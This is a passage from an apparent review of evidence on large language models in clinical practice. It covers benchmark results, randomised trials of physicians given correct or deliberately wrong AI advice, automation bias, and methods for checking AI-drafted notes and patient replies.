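Some of the overconfidence may come from the experiment itself, because the instructions told the model to be decisive and it could not ask for more information. Newer models that can ask still vary in how much they find out. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 of them on 20 blood cancer cases in which they could request further details one at a time. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate (correlation 0.69). Models can also overlook information they have been given. *RxEval* (2026), a test of prescribing, gives examples of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ignoring a documented allergy or a current medicine.

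The 100% sensitivity in Cheshire and Merseyside needs more caution than the 46.9%, because the clinician graded each patient with the system's output in view. A problem that both missed would not be counted. To check for this influence, the researchers ran the system repeatedly on the same patients. They estimated from how often its result changed that a judge's agreement with it on whether a patient needed action should not exceed about 88%. The clinician agreed with it in 95.7% of cases, and the researchers attributed the excess to the clinician having seen the output first. Over-trust can therefore distort the measurement of errors as well as the clinician's check.

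### Newer models on real cases

GPT-4 and gpt-oss-120b are both well behind the best models of late 2026. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, a team mostly from US universities and hospitals, test more recent models and keep a public leaderboard (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025). Its current results, mostly from May and June 2026, cover 20 LLMs and four AI tools for clinicians that look up medical sources before answering. The test's 100 core cases are real questions that doctors had sent to specialists at a US academic hospital.

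A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, so leaving out a necessary test counts as an error, as does recommending a dangerous drug. Advice had the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing would have had that potential in 37%. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The tools built for clinicians had the lowest error rates. Every model did worse when physicians changed case details that did not affect the right answer.

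In *ClinEdge*, published in October, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) report far worse results. They gave 32 real cases to seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Microsoft Copilot. Most were orthopaedic cases with an X-ray or scan to read. The two best systems passed 8 cases each. The team chose each case because it contained something they expected models to get wrong, so the pass rate is a poor guide to how the systems would perform with ordinary patients. One of the three lead authors belongs to FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to have their models evaluated on the 28 unpublished cases.

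The study also presented six clinical scenarios as both multiple-choice and open questions, and 16 of the 42 verdicts changed with the format. All seven systems failed on eleven cases, often because they all missed the same finding. A clinician who uses a second AI product to check the first may therefore get the same mistake.

The choice of test cases can matter more than the choice between leading models. Cortico Health's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which uses 900 synthetic patients, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 73.5. However, the company found no statistically significant difference between it and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models.

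### What an average error rate hides

Suppose a tool makes an error in 3% of 1,000 notes. The error rate is 2% in the 900 notes for patients in fairly good health and 12% in the 100 notes for patients who take many medicines. The 3% average describes neither group, and a GP who looks after a care home would see an error rate much closer to 12%.

The Cheshire and Merseyside results show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system's mean score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions, but these factors overlapped too much for the researchers to say which was responsible. Adding a line that described the same patient as White, Asian or Black left the average score almost unchanged. This is reassuring about the effect of recorded ethnicity, but the test could not show whether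 an AI scribe transcribes some accents less accurately.

Averages also don't show how severe the failures were. The researchers estimated that if staff had followed the system's advice without review, 48.3% of the 178 failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. They classed one failure as potentially severe. Counting all the failures equally exaggerates the danger of most of them and makes the potentially severe one easy to miss.

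Average ratings can also hide low scores. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, AI-written notes averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and physicians' notes averaged 4.90. However, 13 of the 150 ratings for AI notes were 3 or lower, compared with 2 of the 150 for physicians' notes.

Breaking results down by severity and patient group takes far more cases than most of these tests contain. The Tortus team had 25 consultations, too few to compare older patients with younger ones. Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a tool made a potentially fatal error in one note in 1,000, a test of 450 independent notes would have a 64% chance of finding no such errors.

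## Randomised experiments with clinicians given AI advice

Testing a model on its own leaves out the clinician who reads the advice and decides what to do. To measure how the advice affects that decision, researchers give doctors written descriptions of patients, called vignettes, and usually choose at random which doctors get help from an LLM. Because the researchers know the best answer to each case and can plant wrong advice, they can also measure how much right advice improves doctors' decisions and how much wrong advice worsens them.

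### GPT-4 alongside the usual references

The best-known early trial is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians, 24 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. One group could use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference sources, and the other had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data) from −4 to 8. Sánchez points out that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the average time per case as 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

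GPT-4 scored 92% on the cases by itself, so the physicians with access to it got almost none of the benefit it could have given them. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

The same team's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, covered management, meaning the choice of tests and treatments. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 practising physicians answered questions on five cases, again with or without GPT-4, and this time GPT-4 helped. Mitchell (2025) says in *Better Together*, a statement from one of the hospitals involved, that physicians using it made safer decisions and spent more time on each case. The extra time may account for some of the improvement, because doctors who think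 for longer may do better even without a model.

### A first or a second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tried to make GPT-4 more useful to physicians by changing how they worked with it. They reused the cases and marking scheme from Goh's diagnosis trial and instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's. Seventy US physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. In one group the model gave its opinion first, while in the other the physicians answered using ordinary references, pasted their answers into the system and then revised them.

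Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the model's advice before answering and 82% when they saw it after giving a first answer, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% for physicians using only ordinary references. The trial had no separate control group, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the group who saw the advice later. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore occurred within one group, and a second look at the case may have produced part of it. The 75% and 85% scores come from different randomly assigned groups, but physicians who knew they could revise their answers may have put less effort into their first attempt.

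After physicians saw the model's second opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four. The paper does not report these changes separately for right and wrong advice, so it cannot show how often wrong advice caused them.

The physicians' answers also influenced the model. It was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer. But when it was given that answer, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A GP who types "I think this is gout, do you agree?" may just get their own opinion repeated back.

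### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received unaltered LLM suggestions for six vignettes. The other received suggestions with clinically significant errors deliberately inserted in three of the six. All the physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those whose suggestions contained errors reasoned less accurately than the other group, despite their training.

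This design compares wrong advice with right advice, so the gap between the groups combines two effects. Physicians given wrong advice miss the benefit of right advice, and some also abandon a right answer of their own. Only a comparison with no advice can separate these effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, and incorrect support reduced accuracy below participants' unaided level.

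Junior doctors appear more vulnerable. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) written reports of 15 invented breast imaging cases, each with a cancer risk estimate presented as AI-generated. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had generated the cases and estimates, and two radiologists had checked and sometimes adjusted them. Residents recommended the right management in 84.0% of cases with a correct estimate and 67.3% of cases with a wrong one.

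| Residents | Right management, correct estimate | Right management, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage (10) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced (10) | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For cancers, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was wrong. They were also more confident in the wrong estimates than the advanced residents were. Each group had only ten residents, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. An older mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience protects less. Its 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a simulated image-reading AI, which established its credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

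An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a small experiment with ten NHS breast-screening readers, whose median sensitivity on cancers the AI had missed was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI on. He also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some apparent over-trust in AI may therefore be over-trust in advice of any kind.

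### Right and wrong advice in dermatology

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran the experiment that best separates the gains from AI advice from the losses. They tested 46 physicians from 21 countries on multiple-choice questions about skin disease, and planted no errors in the advice. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from Llama-4 Scout with the guideline and textbook passages it had cited in support. The physicians rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own answers.

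Physicians' accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They adopted the model's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64%) where they had first been wrong and the model was right. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (65%) where they had first been right and the model was wrong.

In the published counts, the model was right in 644 decisions and wrong in 92, an error rate of 12.5%. With its advice, physicians' accuracy rose by about 16 points (from 73.4% to 89.6%) when the model was right and fell by about 18 points (from 52.2% to 33.7%) when it was wrong. Physicians' unaided accuracy was lower on the questions the model got wrong, which suggests that some questions were hard for both, so there were fewer correct answers that wrong advice could change.

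The net effect then depends on how often the model is wrong:

Net change in accuracy = (1 − error rate) × gain − error rate × loss

The next table applies Chanda and colleagues' gain and loss to models with other error rates. This assumes that a model's error rate would not change how physicians respond to each right or wrong answer.

| Model's error rate | Right answers gained per 1,000 | Right answers lost per 1,000 | Net change |
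|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 153 | 9 | +144 |
| 12.5% (as tested) | 141 | 23 | +118 |
| 30% | 113 | 55 | +58 |
| 47% | 86 | 87 | −1 |
| 73% | 44 | 135 | −91 |

On these figures, advice does more good than harm until the model is wrong almost half the time. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which one model's error rate was higher than that. GPT-4o, reading chest images directly, was right in only 27% of cases (the 73% error rate in the last row), while ChatGPT-5, working from radiologists' written descriptions, was right in 76%. A hospital that had tested only the second arrangement would greatly underestimate the error rate of the first.

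The break-even point also assumes that losing a right answer matters no more than gaining one. If each loss did three times as much harm as each gain did good, the break-even error rate would fall from 47% to about 23%. Some patients would also be worse off even if the tool helped overall. At the 5% error rate, nine patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong answer from a doctor who would have been right without the tool.

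These calculations rest on few wrong answers from the model, only 48 of which came in decisions where the physician had first been right. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered its answers without the model, so some of the 16-point gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

### Training, explanations and confidence signals

The trials have not isolated the effect of training, which is the easiest remedy to recommend. Every participant in the wrong-advice trial had taken the AI-literacy course, so training did not prevent the harm, though it may have reduced it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial of 60 physicians in Pakistan that also cannot show the effect of training, because all of them were trained and only their access to an LLM varied. A direct test would give the same wrong advice to trained and untrained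 doctors.

Another common proposal is to have the model explain its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed 20 published cases. The first group had no help. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and the fourth saw its step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

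| GPT-4 output | Accuracy compared with no help | Wrong diagnoses followed, explanation also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with a list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with hardly any explanation. Some of the advantage over the list came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this, but it was no longer significant when they kept only cases in which all three outputs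 were equally right or wrong. The result for the list is still concerning, because a GP would typically ask an LLM for a list of possible diagnoses.

Citations can also mislead. Physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one cited passage supported a wrong answer, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without supporting the claim, and checking whether it does takes more reading than confirming that the source exists. The physicians judged the support themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may also have read its sources generously. An experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random would show whether the citations caused physicians to change their answers.

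In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), letting physicians see a model look things up made little difference to how often they ranked its wrong answers first. Three physicians ranked the outputs of three models on 315 cases. Among the cases OpenAI's o3 got wrong, they ranked it first in 23.9% when it could use search and other tools, and in 27.4% when it could not. This is a rough measure of over-trust, because one output had to be ranked first even when all three were wrong. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier trial of biased AI recommendations, by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), found that visual explanations did not remove the harm.

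The clearest success so far is a confidence signal. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three vignettes contained planted errors, the same proportion as in the earlier wrong-advice trial. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green warning. The rating was the average judgement of three LLMs from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

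The trial tested the two additions together, so either could have produced most of the effect. It also tested the three checking models on errors that researchers had inserted, which may be easier to detect than errors a model makes itself. When models miss the same errors, as they did in Sharma and colleagues' tests, the panel might show a green light beside a wrong answer.

### Recording a judgement first

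A clinician can also decide what they think before looking at the advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on trainee teachers in China, not clinicians. Of the 240 participants, 160 saw AI recommendations for 12 classroom problems, and half of the recommendations were misleading. GPT-4 drafted the texts and the researcher revised them. With misleading advice, the odds of a right answer were 1.9 times as high for those who recorded their own judgement first. With good advice, the odds were 0.82 times as high (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13). This difference could be chance, but judging first may also have made right answers less likely when the advice was good.

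Any accuracy lost on right advice matters because most advice from a good model is right. In an invented example, if judging a case before seeing the advice saves 15 points of accuracy when the advice is wrong and loses 2 points when it is right, it improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than about 12% of the time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, where the model usually gave good advice, physicians who saw its opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first.

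Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the model's answer can still be misled by it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had all recorded an answer before they saw the model's, yet they abandoned a correct one in 17 of 48 decisions. Judging first also takes time in clinical use, since the GP does the diagnostic work before the tool contributes anything. If a practice adopts the habit, Everett and colleagues' overlap figures are a reason for clinicians to write their judgement where the model cannot read it.

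### When the model does better alone

In several of these experiments, the model working alone scored higher than the clinicians who used it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), GPT-5's help raised physicians' accuracy on kidney disease by 20 points, but GPT-5 alone still scored higher. The gain was much larger than in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, perhaps partly because physicians in the nephrology trial's comparison group had no reference sources. The experiments marked answers differently, so figures in the table are comparable only within a row.

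| Experiment | Model | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout with sources | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated) |

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the difference between the model and the clinicians using it could have been due to chance. Reviews support the pattern in the table but do not show that it always holds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, concluded that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinician–AI teams outperformed both the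 clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

The dermatology counts show how a check can lower accuracy. Viewed as reviewers of the model's 736 answers, the physicians caught about a third of its errors, ending with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the model was wrong. But they also ended with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where it was right, mostly because they stuck to their own first choice. If they had accepted every answer from the model, they would have had 644 right answers instead of 608.

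Clinicians can under-use good advice as well as over-trust AI. In an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an image-reading AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the experiment, proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure.

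Four commentators argue, in an article reported by the medical information service epocrates, that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians, or than physicians in control of AI, at five basic cognitive tasks. One of them runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The averages undermine the assumption that a clinician plus a model must be at least as accurate as the better of the two alone. They do not justify removing the clinician, because a review that lowers the average score could still prevent harm if it catches the dangerous errors, and none of the scores in the table measures how dangerous each error was. An NHS trust that relies on clinicians to review AI advice needs to know how often they correct wrong advice and how often they replace correct advice with an error.

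### What a vignette leaves out

Defenders of human review also reply that the model in these experiments relied on work people had already done. Someone had talked to the patient, examined them, chosen the tests and written down the relevant results. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases assumed these skills instead of testing them. In the experiment Sivanathan and colleagues described, members of the public got poor results by chatting with models, which suggests how much that preparation matters. A GP also knows things that may never reach the prompt, such as whether this patient usually plays down pain or can get to the hospital for a scan.

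The reply is a strong argument against replacing clinicians, but a weaker one for the claim that AI advice fails once a doctor has to take the history. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians held simulated consultations with or without live help from an AI. The correct diagnosis was among their top three in 105 of 140 consultations with the AI (75%) and 78 of 120 without it (65%). After adjustment, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). The advice helped physicians even though they had to gather the facts themselves. The study did not test how the AI would have performed if it had run the consultation.

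### From the experiment to the surgery

Researchers plant many errors so that a small trial can measure how doctors respond to them. In the first wrong-advice trial, half the vignettes given to the affected group contained an error, as did half of those in the confidence-signal trial. This exaggerates the average harm. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 18 points on the cases where it appears, average accuracy falls by 9 points when half the advice is wrong, but by less than 1 point when 5% is. Frequent errors may also make doctors look better at resisting each one, because people who keep meeting errors become suspicious. When errors are rare, a GP may see a hundred good suggestions before the first bad one.

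Participants also know they are in a study. Everett and colleagues reminded participants that the output could contain errors, encouraged them to challenge it and told them to put quality before quantity. The average case took more than ten minutes. Chanda and colleagues made physicians rate every cited passage before giving a final answer, which GPs do not have to do in routine work. Each of these conditions probably makes doctors more careful than they would be at work. However, volunteers for AI studies may like the technology more than their colleagues do, and so trust it more.

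Vignette studies involve no real patients, so it is also hard to estimate how much harm a wrong answer would cause. A GP who accepts a wrong diagnosis may drop it when the blood tests come back, or may never order the test that would have revealed the mistake. Better answers do not guarantee better health either. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a trial with real patients in which clinicians' decisions improved but patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

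## Experiments on finding mistakes in AI-written text

The doctors in the vignette experiments had to diagnose a patient or choose a treatment. Staff who use AI for drafting, its most common use in the NHS, instead read a finished draft and either approve it or change it. Researchers can measure how well clinicians check these drafts by planting errors in them.

### Faulty replies to patients

Patients at many US clinics can write to their doctor through a website or app called a patient portal, and some clinics use an LLM to draft the replies. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues studied how well doctors check these drafts. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulation, each doctor reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited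 the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four of the 18 drafts that contained a significant error. One misspelt a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach bugs for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

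The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes an experiment in which 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis. One doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. The paper also reports the participants' opinions of the tool.

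| The AI drafts were... | Doctors who agreed |
|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% |
| Trustworthy | 90% |
| Less mental work | 80% |
| Safe to use | 75% |
| Empathetic | 75% |
| Accurate | 70% |

The detection rate was therefore about one third. If one draft in ten contained an important error, nearly seven in every hundred would still contain one after a check this weak.

Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. All 20 doctors saw AI drafts, so nobody knows how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. The sample was also small, and four errors cannot represent everything an LLM gets wrong. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, and a better model would make fewer. Doctors might then miss a larger share of them, as people do in visual searches when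 targets are rare.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate. Omissions should be harder to notice, but these doctors may have done as well on them because they could read the patient's message alongside the draft and see which symptoms the reply had left out. A GP checking a scribe's note may have only their memory of the conversation to compare it with.

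*The Burden of Reviewing LLM-Generated Content* (Ohde and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) is an opinion article, though it is often cited alongside this experiment. According to the summary in *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026), it argues that people have underestimated the mental effort of reviewing LLM text, because humans take the path of least effort and lean on automation. Wade Swenson, founder of the Rural Cancer Institute, wrote in a 2025 post about the article that the team, from the Mayo Clinic in the US, wants responsibility to be shared instead of falling on the clinician alone.

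### What an edit count can hide

Counting edits takes less effort than planting errors because software can do it automatically. Many researchers use edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the draft into the final text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, lists it as a common measure.

A low count can mean that the draft was good or that the reader was careless. In this invented example, two practices correct the same share of their drafts.

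| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 4% | 10% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 30% |
| Drafts corrected | 3% | 3% |
| Signed documents with a serious error | 1% | 7% |

A manager who saw only the third row would think the practices equally safe.

Frequent editing does not prove careful checking either. In Biro's experiment, at least 65% of doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. At least 20% of the doctors therefore edited each faulty draft but left the error in.

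The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, published in January 2026, describes an AI summary that called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, "severe" when it was "moderate". Correcting that error changes one word, whereas softening the opening of a letter may change twenty.

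Published edit figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a pilot in July and August 2024, 31 US physicians used an AI scribe, and its supplier reported how much of the text they edited (*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). The review *Beyond accuracy and time saved* gives the median as 9% of each note, with wide variation. In a study of 384 hospital discharges, physicians used AI-generated text in 57% of their final summaries, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Neither figure shows whether the text they kept was correct.

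A larger study compared AI replies with doctors' real replies instead of relying on doctors' edits, but this measure has a similar weakness. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes the study's analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The AI replies were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that drafts often created more editing work than they saved. However, that conclusion is based on how much a draft differed from the real reply, not on how long a doctor would spend on it. A doctor might happily send a draft worded differently from their own reply, and the real replies may also have contained mistakes.

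### How long reading and editing take

Few researchers have timed how long it takes to check AI-written text. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a UK review of 57 studies published up to the end of 2025, found that few measured the editing burden. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. That is more than twice the two minutes allowed for a careful check in the invented example of 10,000 notes.

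Users face other delays besides reading the draft. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison of AI scribes in which users needed four to seven steps to sign in and start the product. The draft note for a 15-minute consultation took about a minute to appear, and with most products the user had to copy it into the record by hand.

Early results on AI-drafted replies to patients are now mainly of historical interest. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* put the saving at about 20 seconds a message and warned that reviewing drafts might cancel it out. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) shows how that could happen. It followed 75 staff at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages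 never received a reply, so it produced four unneeded drafts for each message that staff answered. Glancing at each of those four for five seconds would use up a 20-second saving.

Summaries appear to take less time with AI, but the benefit depends on which errors the reader catches. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* cites a study of rehabilitation discharge summaries in which the median completion time fell from 23 minutes to 10. Reviewers then checked a sample of 11 summaries for safety and found that nine contained at least one error needing a therapist's verification. The sample is too small to give an error rate, but it shows that the 13 minutes saved should be assessed alongside the errors.

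Clinicians may also value a draft that saves them no time. TechTarget quotes researchers who tested a discharge summary tool and found that "burnout improved when clock time did not". The researchers thought physicians found it easier to refine a draft than to start from nothing.

### Links to the source

Suppliers have tried to make checking easier by linking each statement in a summary to its source. For example, the reader can click on "diabetes medication increased because of worsening control" to see the entry it came from.

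*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* (2025) describes an AI summary that gave a plausible but false reason for a change in treatment. The summary said that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine because the patient's diabetes control was worsening. In the full record, the doctor had increased the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A reader would need the original entry to spot the error. The clinicians who rated the summaries found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians, so replacing the AI with clinicians would not have removed the need for a check.

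Links help readers check a claim only if they lead to the relevant lines. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that citations usually point to a whole web page, article or guideline section, which busy professionals may not have time to read. Readers also tend to treat the presence of a citation as proof. The paper proposes exact quotations instead and tests whether models can supply them. The test used software to simulate the reader's check, so it cannot show whether doctors check quotations faster or better.

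The best evidence from people using links comes from Duke Health, a US hospital group that built a tool called Scout to search and summarise patient records. Scout links each statement it produces to the relevant passage. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues gave 20 clinical staff ten cases each, such as preparing a patient's history for a cancer meeting. Each person did five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order, and was told to verify Scout's output. Senior physicians then scored the results without knowing which method had produced them.

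| | Record alone | With Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 32.8 | 24.1 |

The times include writing the request and waiting for the answer. On a scale of 0 to 10, completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher, which could be due to chance. The gain in completeness matters because staff cannot find omissions by clicking links, which are attached only to sentences that are in the text. Scout's search may have found material that staff would otherwise have missed.

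The trial does not show how much the links contributed to the saving, because the comparison group had no AI. Gao and colleagues also planted no errors, and average scores can hide a rare but dangerous error. A better test of the links would give every participant the same summary, including some false statements, but provide links to only half the participants. Participants felt slightly less sure of their own performance with Scout, perhaps because they had not found the information themselves.

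### Highlighting doubtful passages

Another approach is to tell the clinician where to look. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built software that flags sentences in the summary in red if the source may not support them, and sentences in the source in blue if they contain important facts that the summary seems to have left out.

To decide which sentences to flag, a second model (GPT-5-mini) grades every sentence five times and the software averages the grades. The cut-off for flagging has to catch errors without flagging nearly every sentence. The researchers choose it using documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, has already labelled the errors. In their main tests, they aimed to leave at most 15% of omissions unflagged on average, and to have unflagged hallucinations in at most 15% of documents.

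The software met these targets, but the amount a doctor would have to read to check every flag varied greatly. For summaries of doctor–patient conversations, it flagged 29% of the sentences in the transcript as possible omissions. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it flagged 66% of the sentences in the source record, an average of 236 per patient.

Three clinicians then carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. They had to highlight important content missing from each summary and edit the text. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model, had written the summaries.

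| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions highlighted by clinicians or flagged by software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The headline figure of 79.0% counts an omission as covered once the software has flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The rise in what clinicians highlighted themselves could be due to chance. In an automated comparison of the edited summaries, omissions fell by similar amounts with and without the flags. Clinicians also edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates. So the flags showed clinicians more errors, but there is no good evidence yet that they led to better documents.

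Without flags, these clinicians found only half of the omissions, even though they knew they were looking for them and spent more than 11 minutes on each document, far longer than a GP could. Some of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what matters, because GPT-5 selected the facts that counted.

### A second model as checker

If a clinician has no time to compare a note with the transcript, another LLM can make the comparison in seconds. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI company Composo, tested how well this works. They took accurate consultation notes and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. An LLM then scored both versions against the transcript. Random guessing would give the flawed copy the lower score about half the time.

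Across eight setups, the checker ranked the flawed copy lower 79–94% of the time when the researchers had added or altered something, but only 50–63% of the time when they had removed a fact. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not solve the problem. An open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model no text to examine.

Detection improved when Fox and colleagues had the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive version detected 36.9% of notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. A more cautious version detected 24.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and its alerts named the missing fact.

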